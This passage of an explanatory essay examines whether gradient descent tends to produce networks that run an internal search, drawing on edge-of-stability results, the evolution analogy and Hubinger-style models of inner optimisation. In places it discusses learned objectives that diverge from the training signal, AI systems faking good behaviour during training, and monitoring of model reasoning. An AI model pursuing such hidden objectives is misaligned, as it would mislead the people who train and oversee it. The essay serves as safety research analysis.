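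Smaller steps would avoid this, but training would take many more of them. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network called VGG with effectively infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. An ordinary run that never crossed the limit would need a learning rate below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The limit on sharpness at that rate is 12.5, so this run must have taken a very different path through parameter space.

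The two-weight model shows how training can continue after sharpness crosses its limit. With η = 0.03, the limit is about 66.7. Suppose training starts at *a* = 1, *b* = 3.1. This is close to a perfect fit at (1, 3), but gradient descent can't settle at that fit because its sharpness is 80. The last column of the table gives the sharpness of the perfect fit that has the same *b*² − *a*² as the current weights.

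| Step | Loss | *b*² − *a*² | Sharpness of the matching perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 8.61 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8.57 | 83.7 |
| 6 | 4.83 | 8.06 | 80.4 |
| 9 | 18.76 | 5.25 | 63.8 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 55.6 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 3.45 | 55.4 |

Each step multiplies *b*² − *a*² by 1 − 16η² × loss. While the loss is tiny, this factor is close to 1 and *b*² − *a*² barely changes. As the swings grow, the loss grows, and the two weights quickly become more similar in size, which reduces the sharpness. By step 9 the sharpness of the matching fit is below 66.7, so the swings die down and the weights settle at about 1.32 and 2.28. The model started next to one perfect fit and ended at another that was flat enough for the learning rate, and its loss became hundreds of times larger along the way.

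Something similar happens in general. When the parameters are displaced by *x* along the sharp direction, the gradient contains a term proportional to *x*, which drives the swing, and a term proportional to *x*², which points towards higher sharpness. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, the second term pushes it towards lower sharpness. Over many swings the *x* terms cancel because *x* keeps changing sign, but *x*² is always positive, so the push towards lower sharpness accumulates.

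Training on the toy model ends with sharpness well below the limit of 2/η, whereas in real networks it ends just under that limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that this gap is common in simple models, and they constructed a function for which they proved that training ends with sharpness just under 2/η.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, found a simpler description by averaging out the individual swings. They call the averaged path the *central flow*. It is gradient flow with a constraint. The path goes downhill on the loss, but when the sharpness reaches 2/η, it drops any part of the movement that would raise the sharpness further. The learning rate therefore determines both how fast the path moves and which region of parameter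 space it can enter.

The loss provably never rises along the central flow, which is an averaged path. The actual loss can rise because gradient descent swings around this path, like a ball that travels down a valley while bouncing between its walls and is usually above the valley floor. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss doesn't capture this. In the 2024 group's tests, it improved slightly on plain gradient flow before the sharpness reached 2/η but failed afterwards, when most of the discrepancy between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

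The central flow rests on an informal derivation, although its numerical predictions were accurate for several kinds of network. They get worse at very large learning rates and after big spikes in the loss. The theory also covers only training on all the data at once, which almost nobody does in practice. The 2021 experiments showed that with stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness doesn't settle at any predictable value, though larger steps and smaller samples both lead to flatter regions. Theorists are still working on the full-data case. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies it using the mathematics of how a system's long-run behaviour changes abruptly as a setting is varied, as the one-weight model's does at η = 0.25.

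### Weights that never settle

At η = 0.25, the one-weight model jumps between 0 and 6. The slope is −24 at 0 and 24 at 6, so the weight keeps moving. The loss is 36 at both points, so anyone who watched only the loss would wrongly conclude that training had finished.

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues report that large networks do something like this. They trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs with the standard schedule, which divides the learning rate by 10 every 30 passes through the data. At each learning rate, the loss levelled off while the length of the gradient, computed over the whole dataset, stayed roughly constant.

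To check whether the steps were too large or the run too short, Zhang and colleagues tried constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and extended the 0.01 run from 90 passes to 300. The gradient didn't approach zero in any of these runs, or when they trained a language model, Transformer-XL. It did go to zero in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Zhang and colleagues associate the failure to approach zero with hard tasks where the network cannot fit all its training data.

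Sampling noise can stop a step from reducing the loss. Suppose the one-weight model has two data points, (2, 6) and (2, 10), and each step uses one of them at random. The best weight is 4, but the slope there is 8 for the first point and −8 for the second. With η = 0.05, a model that reaches the best weight moves off it at the next step, to 3.6 or 4.4. The version of the descent lemma for this case has an additional term, (η²L/2) × the variance of the sampled gradients. Near a good solution, this term can cancel all of the expected decrease in loss.

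Noise surely contributes, but it doesn't explain the results by itself. If curvature and noise variance were fixed, a smaller learning rate should let the weights settle closer to a point of zero gradient. But Zhang and colleagues found that smaller learning rates gave *larger* gradients, along with more noise and greater sharpness. That fits the edge-of-stability results, in which a smaller learning rate allows training to enter sharper regions. The shape of the loss may also contribute. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) points out that many networks rescale their internal signals to a standard size, and that this can leave no reasonably flat point of zero gradient near the path of training.

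Zhang and colleagues propose that the *distribution* of the weights settles, even when the weights themselves don't. In the example with η = 0.25, the weight never settles, but it always spends half its time at 0 and half at 6. They prove that the average loss over a long enough window stops changing, but note that this places no limit on how high the loss is. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) instead considers the function that the network computes, some features of which can settle statistically even when the weights don't.

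### Harris's "true objective"

If training stops only where the gradient is zero, perhaps it really minimises the gradient. Edouard Harris argues for this in *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, an essay on the AI safety forums. Harris treats the loss as the base objective that a human designer gives to gradient descent, and gradient descent as the mesa-optimiser, with its own "true objective". By this standard, global minima, local minima and saddle points are equally good, because the gradient is zero at all of them.

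Harris illustrates the idea with two runs that differ only in their starting parameters. Optimiser A reaches the lowest possible loss, and Optimiser B stops at a local minimum with a higher loss. Both reduce the gradient to zero, so Harris calls them equally *capable* and says that A is better *aligned* with what the designer wanted. On this view, a larger network makes the true objective and the loss agree more often, without making gradient descent more capable.

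It would be a neat result if it held: the very first optimiser in the story would already have an objective that its designer didn't choose. Harris's formula was a sum of gradients, and in the comments Harris acknowledged that its form was wrong. The natural repair is to use ‖gradient‖, which is zero only when every slope is zero. But the repaired version makes a prediction, and the two-weight model contradicts it. Start at *a* = *b* = 0.1, near the saddle, and take one step with η = 0.03:

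| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 0.100 | 0.172 |
| Loss | 35.76 | 35.30 |
| ‖gradient‖ | 3.38 | 5.77 |

A procedure that minimised the gradient would go to the nearby saddle and stop there with a loss of 36. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction. The loss falls, but the supposed true objective gets 70% worse and keeps getting worse until both weights are near 1.

Large networks provide similar evidence. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* reports that the gradient hardly shrank while a GPT-2 language model improved, and grew while an ImageNet classifier improved. When the loss and the gradient move in different directions, training reduces the loss.

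A commenter on Harris's essay suggested looking for stable equilibria instead. This works better because zero-gradient points differ in whether the update rule returns to them after a small disturbance. Saddles have zero gradient, but almost no starting point leads to one. A perfect fit whose sharpness is above 2/η also repels the parameters, as the run that started beside (1, 3) showed.

Harris is right that Optimiser B would stay in its shallow dip. Such a dip can be stable, and the update rule doesn't compare it with deeper ones elsewhere. But getting stuck in local dips is a limitation of local search, and it doesn't require a second objective.

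### An approximate minimiser with no goal of its own

The mathematics supports a qualified version of Premise 1, which described training as a powerful search for networks that score well. Training lowers the loss over long stretches, but individual steps can raise it. It is also not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss, and the learning rate influences which of several equally good networks it finds.

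These departures from the stated objective are by-products of taking finite steps. Nobody writes a sharpness limit into a training program, and the program never computes the sharpness, yet gradient descent moves as if a limit had been imposed. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the modified loss and the sharpness limit belong to gradient descent's *behavioural* objective, the one an observer would infer from what it does. An observer could likewise fit an objective to a trained network's behaviour, find that it predicts well, and wrongly conclude that the network represents that objective.

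Gradient descent's implicit bias affects which of several equally good networks it finds, and this could matter for learned optimisers. If a network that runs an inner search and one that relies on fixed rules had the same training loss, a preference for flatter solutions might decide between them. So far there is no theoretical reason to expect this preference to favour either one, because the theory describes the curvature of the loss around a set of parameters, not the algorithm those parameters carry out. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they didn't know whether sharp solutions differed from others in any important way.

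## How gradient descent compares with natural selection

Writers on both sides of the dispute have looked for evidence in natural selection, which also works by small improvements and has already produced creatures that plan.

Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution, to a first approximation, as a base optimiser that selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms only carry out heuristics, but human brains also search through possible plans, mostly in pursuit of goals other than copying their genes. This lets people do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers, and things that score badly by its criterion, such as deciding not to have children. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* describes, then attacks, Yudkowsky's version of the analogy, in which the genome corresponds to a network's weights and the ancestral environment to its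 training data. A desire for sex led our ancestors to reproduce, but contraceptives later let people satisfy the same desire without reproducing.

Hubinger and colleagues didn't expect the analogy with evolution to "live up to intense scrutiny". It shows that selection for one thing can produce planners who want another, but not how often this happens. Evolution also produced grass, mushrooms and bacteria, which don't plan. Only a species that plans could ask how often evolution produces planners, so the fact that humans plan is little evidence that planners are a common result.

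### Mutation and selection as a noisy gradient

Natural selection never computes a slope, yet in a simple enough model it follows one. Take a creature with a single heritable number *x* and a fitness *f*(*x*). In each generation, a mutation changes *x* by +ε or −ε with equal probability. The mutant replaces its parent with probability ½ + *k*Δ, where Δ is the mutant's advantage in fitness and *k* is the strength of selection. For small ε, Δ is about ε*f*′ for an upward mutation and −ε*f*′ for a downward one, where *f*′ is the slope of fitness. The average change is therefore

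½ × ε × (½ + *k*ε*f*′) − ½ × ε × (½ − *k*ε*f*′) = *k*ε²*f*′

With *k* = 1, ε = 0.1 and *f*′ = 3, an upward mutation succeeds 80% of the time and a downward one 20% of the time, so the average change is 0.03. Gradient ascent on fitness with a learning rate of *k*ε² = 0.01 would take the same step, and this is equivalent to gradient descent on a loss equal to negative fitness.

In a single generation, *x* rises by 0.1 with probability 40%, falls by 0.1 with probability 10% and otherwise doesn't change. The standard deviation of the change is about 0.064, about twice the average change of 0.03. But over 100 generations on the same slope, the average change adds up to 3, while the standard deviation grows only to about 0.64.

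Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a result of this kind for neural networks of any size and design. Their procedure uses one copy of a network rather than a population. At each step it adds an independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter. It keeps any change that doesn't raise the loss, and keeps a change that raises the loss by Δ*U* with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), where a larger β means stricter selection. When σ is small, the network's average path is that of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

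Under the strictest selection, where the procedure never accepts a rise in the loss, the average step still points straight down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the gradient is.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this strict version on a network with 90 parameters and a deeper one with 7,489, training both to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent. For the deeper network, the average of 100 runs gave essentially the same parameters as gradient descent. The match worsened with larger mutations. In another test with looser selection, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, even though their average followed it. Life on Earth is a single run, so we can infer less about biology from the agreement between averages than it might seem.

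The procedure is also very inefficient in large networks. A mutation of 7,489 parameters is typically about 87σ long, because every parameter moves, but it moves the network only 0.4σ down the gradient on average. With a billion parameters, the mutation is about 32,000σ long and the average progress is still 0.4σ.

### How many mutants it takes to find the gradient

Testing many mutants at each step and keeping the best would reduce the waste. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, derived procedures like this from a population genetics model. The model assumes that each organism carries a single copy of its genome, that selection is strong, and that mutations are rare enough that each spreads or dies out before the next arrives. They proved that the best mutant's step approaches that of stochastic gradient descent as the number of mutants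 goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero, provided that the loss is locally smooth and its slope is not zero.

No real population has infinitely many mutants, so Kucharavy and colleagues also calculated the chance that a random direction comes within 30 degrees of the gradient. The chance is 1 in 6 with two parameters, and their formula gives about 1 in 3,500 with ten and roughly 1 in 10³¹ with a hundred. They conclude that coming this close is unrealistic above 100 dimensions, and the network they were training had 9,854 parameters.

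Even with only 20 mutants per step, the network learned to read handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. Guessing would get about 10%, while ordinary training easily passes 95% on these images. The proposed explanation is that a step doesn't have to resemble the gradient to be useful. In an untrained network, about half of all random directions improve the score. The updates in stochastic gradient descent also vary widely in direction. When they were computed from different samples of four images, the most common angle between two updates was 80 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular.

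So mutation and selection can train a network without closely following the gradient, and researchers have since used related methods on language models. Even if evolution can find the kinds of network that gradient descent finds, it may not follow the same path to them. Kucharavy and colleagues' proof that it does applies only to conditions that no real population could meet.

### From networks back to biology

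AI safety researchers have debated at length online a proof that natural selection follows the gradient of fitness under certain assumptions. In its simplest version, a parent leaves one perfect copy and one mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to found the next generation. The average change then points exactly along the gradient, given four assumptions: fitness is a fixed function of the genome, the genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and they are vanishingly small. A more elaborate version allows many mutations to spread at once through a large population, but it also assumes that individuals exchange genes and that everyone's genes eventually mix with everyone else's.

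None of these assumptions is wholly true of real organisms, as the proof's defender acknowledges. DNA has discrete letters, some mutations are far more common than others, and a mutation can be large. Fitness also isn't fixed. A gazelle's best speed depends on how fast the cheetahs are, and they are evolving too. In this respect, evolution is more like *self-play*, in which a program trains against copies of itself, than like training on a fixed loss.

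The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption about mixing. The two-weight model of the previous section fits its data whenever *ab* = 3 and has a saddle at *a* = *b* = 0. In a population scattered around that saddle, individuals for whom *a* + *b* is positive evolve towards *a* = *b* = √3, and those for whom it is negative evolve towards *a* = *b* = −√3. Both groups end up fitting the data perfectly, but they are in effect two species, because a hybrid that inherits *a* from one group and *b* from the other has *ab* = −3 and a loss of 144, four times the loss at the saddle.

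Gradient descent from any one starting point reaches only one of these solutions. If we average the weights of the two groups, we get *a* = *b* = 0, which is the saddle, with a loss of 36, so the average describes neither group. Results about the average of many runs have the same weakness once the runs diverge.

### Whether "equivalent" is the right word

The most detailed criticism of the forum proof concedes that the average step follows the gradient and disputes that this amounts to an equivalence.

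One problem is that the noise in stochastic gradient descent can link parameters that the proof's model treats as independent. Suppose a network has two parameters whose slopes depend on the same feature of the data. The slopes are 1 and 2 for half the examples and −1 and −2 for the other half. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, stochastic gradient descent moves the pair by (−0.1, −0.2) or (+0.1, +0.2), so the parameters always move in the same direction. The overall gradient is zero, so in the proof's model a mutation is as likely to move them in opposite directions as in the same direction.

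The proof's defender replies that a more realistic model would bring back such correlations. If conditions vary from year to year, a dry year might favour deep roots and thick leaves together, much as a sample of data favours certain changes together. That seems right, but the mutations would still add independent noise, which has no counterpart in stochastic gradient descent.

Step sizes differ too. In the mutation models, the learning rate can vary with the gradient, and under strict selection the average step has the same length everywhere. One defence of the comparison is that practical methods such as Adam also rescale their steps and are still accepted as forms of gradient descent. But Adam trains many networks much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent, and the two methods tend to find solutions with different characteristics, so machine learning researchers care which one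 they use.

Real training also takes large steps, and the comparison fails for these. In the one-weight model at η = 0.3, gradient descent made a jump that nearly doubled the loss, which strict selection would have ruled out. The swings that keep large networks at the edge of stability also depend on steps that raise the loss, so strict selection could not reproduce them.

Large mutations can also escape points where gradient descent gets stuck. If fitness is *x*³, the slope at *x* = 0 is zero, so gradient ascent starting there never moves. Mutation with ε = 0.1 and *k* = 1 escapes, but slowly, because the average change is 0.0001 per generation.

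The most damaging criticism seems to be that the proof had to establish very little. If mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so any rule that prefers fitter mutants must move along the slope on average. By this standard, nearly every optimiser that doesn't directly compute curvature is "equivalent" to gradient descent, including many that behave quite differently in practice.

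Defenders of the analogy reply that it was only ever meant to be loose, and that a systematic tendency to move up the local slope is still a closer similarity than a shared reliance on small steps and luck. Both sides have a point. The mathematics supports conclusions that depend only on local climbing, but not conclusions about implicit bias, because which of several equally good solutions training reaches depends on the noise and the step size, and these differ between gradient descent and natural selection.

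The flat regions that gradient descent tends to find resemble the flat fitness peaks that biologists associate with tolerance of random mutation, but the two may not be equivalent. Kucharavy and colleagues compared digit classifiers and found that the one in the flattest region coped best with corrupted images, as the biology would suggest, but was no better at learning digits it hadn't seen. They had also trained that classifier with techniques that encourage redundancy, so flatness may not explain why it coped better with corrupted images.

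### Genomes build learners

Even if the mathematical match were perfect, the comparison could still fail, because a network's weights directly determine what it does with an input, while a genome shapes a brain that then learns for decades.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, bases an argument on this difference. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in AI abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with, and its proponents often cite the rapid rise of human civilisation as a precedent. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to adjust the gene pool once. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives,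 culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

On this account, civilisation advanced rapidly because people found a way around an enormous bottleneck. AI training has no such bottleneck, since developers spend most of their computation on a single large training run and keep the result. Researchers have tried two-level training, in which an outer process tunes an inner learner. One well-known method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer level, which is far less than a billion times as much. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner-level computation.

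Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to drawing lessons about car safety from a manufacturer that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but once we know why, other manufacturers can learn nothing from them.

The figure of two updates per second is only a guess, and counting one generation of selection as one update is crude. But the gap is so large that the argument would hold even with a thousandfold error, and it is convincing on the specific claim about a sudden leap.

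The same essay also applies this reasoning to goals, where it is less decisive. Pope points out that each brain learns from its own surroundings throughout life. People who like ice cream, for example, like it because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. This makes ancestral and modern humans more like two separate training runs on different data, whereas the usual story treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment.

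That correction applies to individual people but not to the reward system they inherit. Selection shaped our taste for sugar and fat where both were scarce, and in an environment with supermarkets the same taste produces results that selection didn't favour. Something similar can happen with language models. Developers often train a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. If the language model starts producing answers unlike any the reward model learned from, the scores may be badly wrong. The parallel is between the reward model and the inherited reward system, not between gradient descent and evolution as a whole.

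If a model turns out to do the equivalent of using contraceptives, developers can also add such cases to the training data and continue training. Natural selection has no such remedy, since it acts only from one generation to the next.

If lifetime learning is the better counterpart to gradient descent, the relevant comparison is between people's goals and their brains' rewards. Those goals are much closer to reward than to spreading genes, because the brain's rewards strongly influence what people come to want. But people don't simply want reward. Somebody can refuse a drug *because* it would be intensely rewarding, for example, so a learner's goals can still differ from its training signal.

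Some psychologists reject this division of labour. They think that evolution built much more of the mind directly and that lifetime learning matters less. To the extent that they are right, the genome is more like trained weights, and the original analogy is somewhat stronger.

### The information funnel

Evolution may have produced learners because the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections separately. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and takes two bits, so the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the size of the genome.

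Evolution therefore couldn't specify a brain connection by connection. It could shape behaviour only through a limited amount of information, which had to encode compact instructions for growing a brain, a way for that brain to learn, and some signals for it to learn from. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit, because it sets each of the network's weights directly.

The funnel helps to explain why evolution produced inner optimisers and why their goals differ from the one that selection used. A general method of learning or planning takes far less space than a list of responses for every situation, so the funnel favours inner optimisers. It also favours crude goals, because a genome can more easily specify that sugar should taste good than specify the abstract idea of gene frequency, which no human understood until recently. Without the funnel, there is less reason to expect either inner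 optimisers or goals so far from the one that selection used.

Some reason remains, because networks face a milder version of the same constraint. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. If it trains on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about four characters each, the text takes up about 40 terabytes, or 2,000 times as much. Such a model can't memorise everything, so it has to find regularities. But a good regularity can be a fact, a rule of grammar or a well-tuned heuristic, and needn't be a method of searching.

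Direct access to the weights does not give developers full control over a model's inner circuits. Developers choose what to reward, but gradient descent determines which circuits produce the rewarded behaviour. One writer in the online debate therefore went too far in claiming that whoever controls the training data can use gradient descent to mould those circuits as desired. Training changed the weights of the maze agent from the 2019 paper directly, without a genome in between, yet nothing in that training distinguished doors from red things.

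### Loops in genes and loops in weights

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that gradient descent and natural selection also differ in how easily they can build a loop. A conventional optimiser runs in a loop, producing a candidate, scoring it and trying another. Genes are well suited to building loops, because a cell can use the same gene to make a protein thousands of times and a neuron can fire over and over. A single mutation may therefore add a part that acts repeatedly for a lifetime.

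The essay argues that the weights of a standard network are reused far less. A *forward pass* is one trip of the data through the network's layers, from input to output, and each layer has its own weights. A program that scores ten plans in turn can store the scoring routine once and call it ten times. A network that did this layer by layer would need ten copies of the routine, and gradient descent would have to build each of them. A search that is short as a computer program may therefore take many weights to implement in a network. This challenges the idea that search is a compact solution, which was one of the reasons Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting training to find it.

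Gradient descent can produce parts that are useful only in combination, as long as a weak version of the combination already helps. Natural selection mostly has the same requirement. Another argument in the essay is that such parts should rarely emerge, because gradient descent evaluates each weight separately. This is partly right, since each slope is calculated as if the other weights were fixed. In the two-weight model, training is stuck at *a* = *b* = 0 because changing either weight alone doesn't help, but random starting weights are almost never exactly zero. At *a* = *b* = 0.1, each weight makes the other slightly useful, and a single step raised both to 0.172.

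The point about reuse also has exceptions. The author allows one for recurrent networks, which pass data through the same weights repeatedly. Transformers, which run today's language models, don't reuse weights from layer to layer, but they apply each layer's weights at every position in the text, so one routine could score several plans in parallel. A language model also runs a complete forward pass for every token it writes, and each pass can read what earlier passes wrote. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can therefore propose a plan, criticise it and try another. The author accepts this but treats it as separate from a search hidden inside one forward pass. The distinction matters for monitoring because people can at least read the text.

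The essay's author abandoned the draft after finding research in which small transformers appeared to run a form of gradient descent internally when given example problems. The author published the draft with an admission that its thesis had been "empirically falsified years ago", but later retracted this in a note at the top. There the author wrote that the research had found a strange variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems, and that this didn't show that training easily finds looping optimisers in general.

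The retraction seems justified, provided the original claim was that such algorithms are *hard* to reach. A single example in a suitable architecture shows that they can be reached, but they could still be hard to reach. It does move the question from the structure of genes and weights to what experiments find inside networks.

### Pretraining as evolution, the prompt as a lifetime

Some defenders of the analogy respond by matching its parts differently. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Pretraining, the first round of training on text, would then correspond to evolution, and reading a prompt would correspond to a lifetime. On this view there are two levels after all, and gradient descent builds a learner, as evolution did.

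This restores the structure, and it answers the objection that weights merely respond while genomes build learners. But the proportions differ. Some current models can take in about a million tokens at once. Even if every token counts as one update of the inner learner, that is about 1,200 times fewer updates than Pope estimates for a human generation, and most training sequences are much shorter. A pretrained model also knows a great deal before it reads the first word of a prompt, whereas a newborn has most of its learning ahead of it.

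A model normally loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends, as an animal loses what it has learned when it dies. An AI agent that saves notes for later sessions has something like a culture, and so does a model that trains on text written by its predecessors. Pope regards training on self-generated data as one of the riskier routes to rapid progress, because the feedback could move a system away from human values. Even so, he doesn't expect such training to produce a jump in capabilities as large as the one humans made.

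The revised analogy also leaves out goals. Evolution produced learners with built-in rewards that stay much the same across situations. In-context learning would pose the danger described in the warning only if the model had a comparable criterion that persisted across prompts, and a model can learn quickly from examples without one.

### Which conclusions carry over

How much the comparison is worth depends on what someone wants to infer from it.

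| Conclusion drawn from evolution | What it requires | Does it carry over to gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement can stall at a solution that is only locally good | Small local steps | Yes |
| Selecting for one result can produce a system that aims at another | A score based on behaviour, and aims that coincide during training | Yes, though the maze example shows this without evolution |
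| Training will choose the same solution as evolution among equally good ones | Matching noise and step sizes | No |
| Inner optimisers are likely | Pressure to build general learners, and parts that can act repeatedly | Uncertain: there is no genome-sized funnel, but transformers reuse weights in some ways |
| Learned objectives will be as remote from the base objective as human goals are from reproduction | Crude inherited rewards and slow correction | Probably not by default |
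| Abilities will leap suddenly, as in human history | A vast gap in speed between two levels of learning | Not in standard training |

Premise 10 of the reassuring argument, that natural selection produced optimisers with a different objective, holds. Premise 11, that this outcome depended on features that gradient descent lacks, is only partly true. Those features help to explain why human goals are so remote from reproduction and why selection favoured general learners. But they aren't necessary for a mismatch between what a process selects for and what its products pursue, which can arise whenever products with different objectives get the same score.

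The argument from evolution is therefore weaker than Yudkowsky's version suggests, but it still has some value. It provides one example of an optimiser producing optimisers, under conditions that differ from modern training in several relevant ways. The defender of the forum proof similarly expects any specific evidence about networks to override the analogy fairly easily.

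## Theoretical arguments on whether training favours networks that search

Theorists have also tried to work out, without relying on evolution, when an inner search would help a neural network and whether gradient descent would produce one.

Training could favour networks that search for either of two reasons. Such a network might have a lower loss than the alternatives, in which case the argument requires only that training searches for low loss. Or it might have the same loss as other networks, and the implicit bias of training might favour it over them. Writers often switch between these reasons without saying so, though an objection to one may not apply to the other.

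### Splitting the work between training and running

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that finding a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well at a task takes some minimum number of bits of optimisation, in Yudkowsky's sense. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can do it each time it runs by searching for a good action. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few fixed rules are enough to play it perfectly. But the best chess programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

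Their budget model describes the trade-off. Training supplies P bits of optimisation in total. There are N types of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network itself does *x* bits of optimisation whenever it runs, and building that ability uses up *f*(*x*) bits of training. The rest of the training goes into tuning heuristics, and the N types of task have to share it. Each task therefore gets

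(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training arrives at the *x* that makes this total largest.

Suppose P = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 10*x*, and the network has only enough computing power for *x* to reach 20. The totals are:

| Types of task (N) | No search (*x* = 0) | Some search (*x* = 10) | Maximum search (*x* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 190 | 180 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
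| 50 | 20 | 28 | 36 |

Suppose each bit of search uses up ten bits of tuning. Tuning has to be divided among the tasks, so with N types of task, those ten bits would have given each one 10/N bits. The network can apply its whole search to whichever task comes up, so one bit of search gives every task a full bit. Search therefore gives more than tuning when N is above 10. The best network doesn't search at all with 5 types of task, but searches as much as it can with 50.

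P does not affect where the switch occurs. Doubling it to 2,000 would raise every total in the table but leave the best *x* in each row unchanged. In this version of the model, more varied training favours inner search, but longer training does not.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and the result depends heavily on some of them, such as the assumption that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose the 50 types of task are mazes that fall into five families, and heuristics tuned for one maze work for its whole family. Then N is effectively 5, and the best network doesn't search. They concede that N is vague for this sort of reason. Real tasks usually have a lot in common. For example, almost all writing in English shares a grammar.

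The model also assumes that the amount of training needed to build a search doesn't depend on N. This is only partly true. Search algorithms look much the same whatever they are used for, but a good chess search needs a sense of which positions are promising, and this doesn't help in Go. If every bit of search needed one extra bit of training per type of task, *x* bits of search would need *f*(*x*) = (10 + N)*x* bits of training. Each bit of search would then take 1 + 10/N bits of tuning away from each task, which is always more than it provides, so search would never be worth building.

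The sudden switch from no search to maximum search comes from the assumption that each bit of search adds the same penalty. If *f*(*x*) = *x*² instead, each further bit adds a larger penalty than the last, and the best *x* is N/2 until it reaches the limit of 20. The best *x* is then 2.5 bits with 5 types of task and 15 bits with 30. Such a network would use both heuristics and search, which seems more realistic than either extreme.

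### Short descriptions of complicated policies

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that base optimisers tend to favour simpler algorithms, and that a search can be a compressed version of a complicated policy. Suppose a list of left and right turns takes one bit per turn, and a program for solving any maze takes 4,000 bits. For a single maze with 100 turns, the list is much shorter. The program is shorter for 50 such mazes, whose lists take 5,000 bits in total, or for one maze with 5,000 turns. With a strong enough bias towards short descriptions, training on just that one maze might therefore produce a general maze solver. However, compression would not help a classifier trained on random labels, because the labels have no pattern to exploit.

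The compression argument relies much more on implicit bias than the budget model does. If the list and the solver both solve every training maze, they have the same loss, so only a bias towards short descriptions favours the solver.

The argument also needs a definition of "short". Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments*, part of a longer report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two. *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the code a person would need to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. *Parameter simplicity* is roughly how few parameters the network uses to run it. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* pointed out that a search that runs in a loop may need little code but many parameters.

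Carlsmith prefers to think of simplicity in terms of parameters, because they are a resource that training actually has to allocate. An algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other work that lowers the loss. On this account, training could favour simple algorithms without a separate bias towards them. But the advantage goes to the algorithm that uses the fewest parameters, which may not be a search.

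Training may also favour networks that search when the task involves predicting people who plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to predict human behaviour needs some way of reasoning about optimisation, and might reuse it to optimise. This is especially relevant to language models, because people wrote most of the text they first train on. Finding good moves in a chess position, for example, helps to predict what a grandmaster will say about it. The argument concerns abilities more than objectives, since a model can work out how a character in a novel would take revenge without having revenge as its own objective.

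### Whether small steps lead there

Even if a network that searches would have the lowest loss, gradient descent still has to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues call this *reachability*. Because gradient descent is a local method, it needs a path through parameter space along which performance improves nearly all the way, but an optimisation algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place.

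We can add this to the budget model. Suppose that search does nothing until training has put 500 bits into it, after which each bit of search takes another 10 bits, as before. With 50 types of task, maximum search now takes 700 bits in total. The remaining 300 bits go to tuning, so each task gets 300/50 + 20 = 26 bits, which is still more than the 20 bits available without search. But a training process that puts each bit wherever it helps immediately would put them all into tuning, because tuning always helps a little and unfinished search doesn't, and it would end up with the worse network.

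This problem is less serious if a partial search is useful. In chess, looking one move ahead prevents many blunders, and looking two moves ahead prevents more. The components of a search can also be useful separately. A network might learn to predict the results of moves for one task and to judge positions for another. A small change that connects the two could then produce a simple search. For problems where nothing works until the whole plan is right, there may be no gradual path to search.

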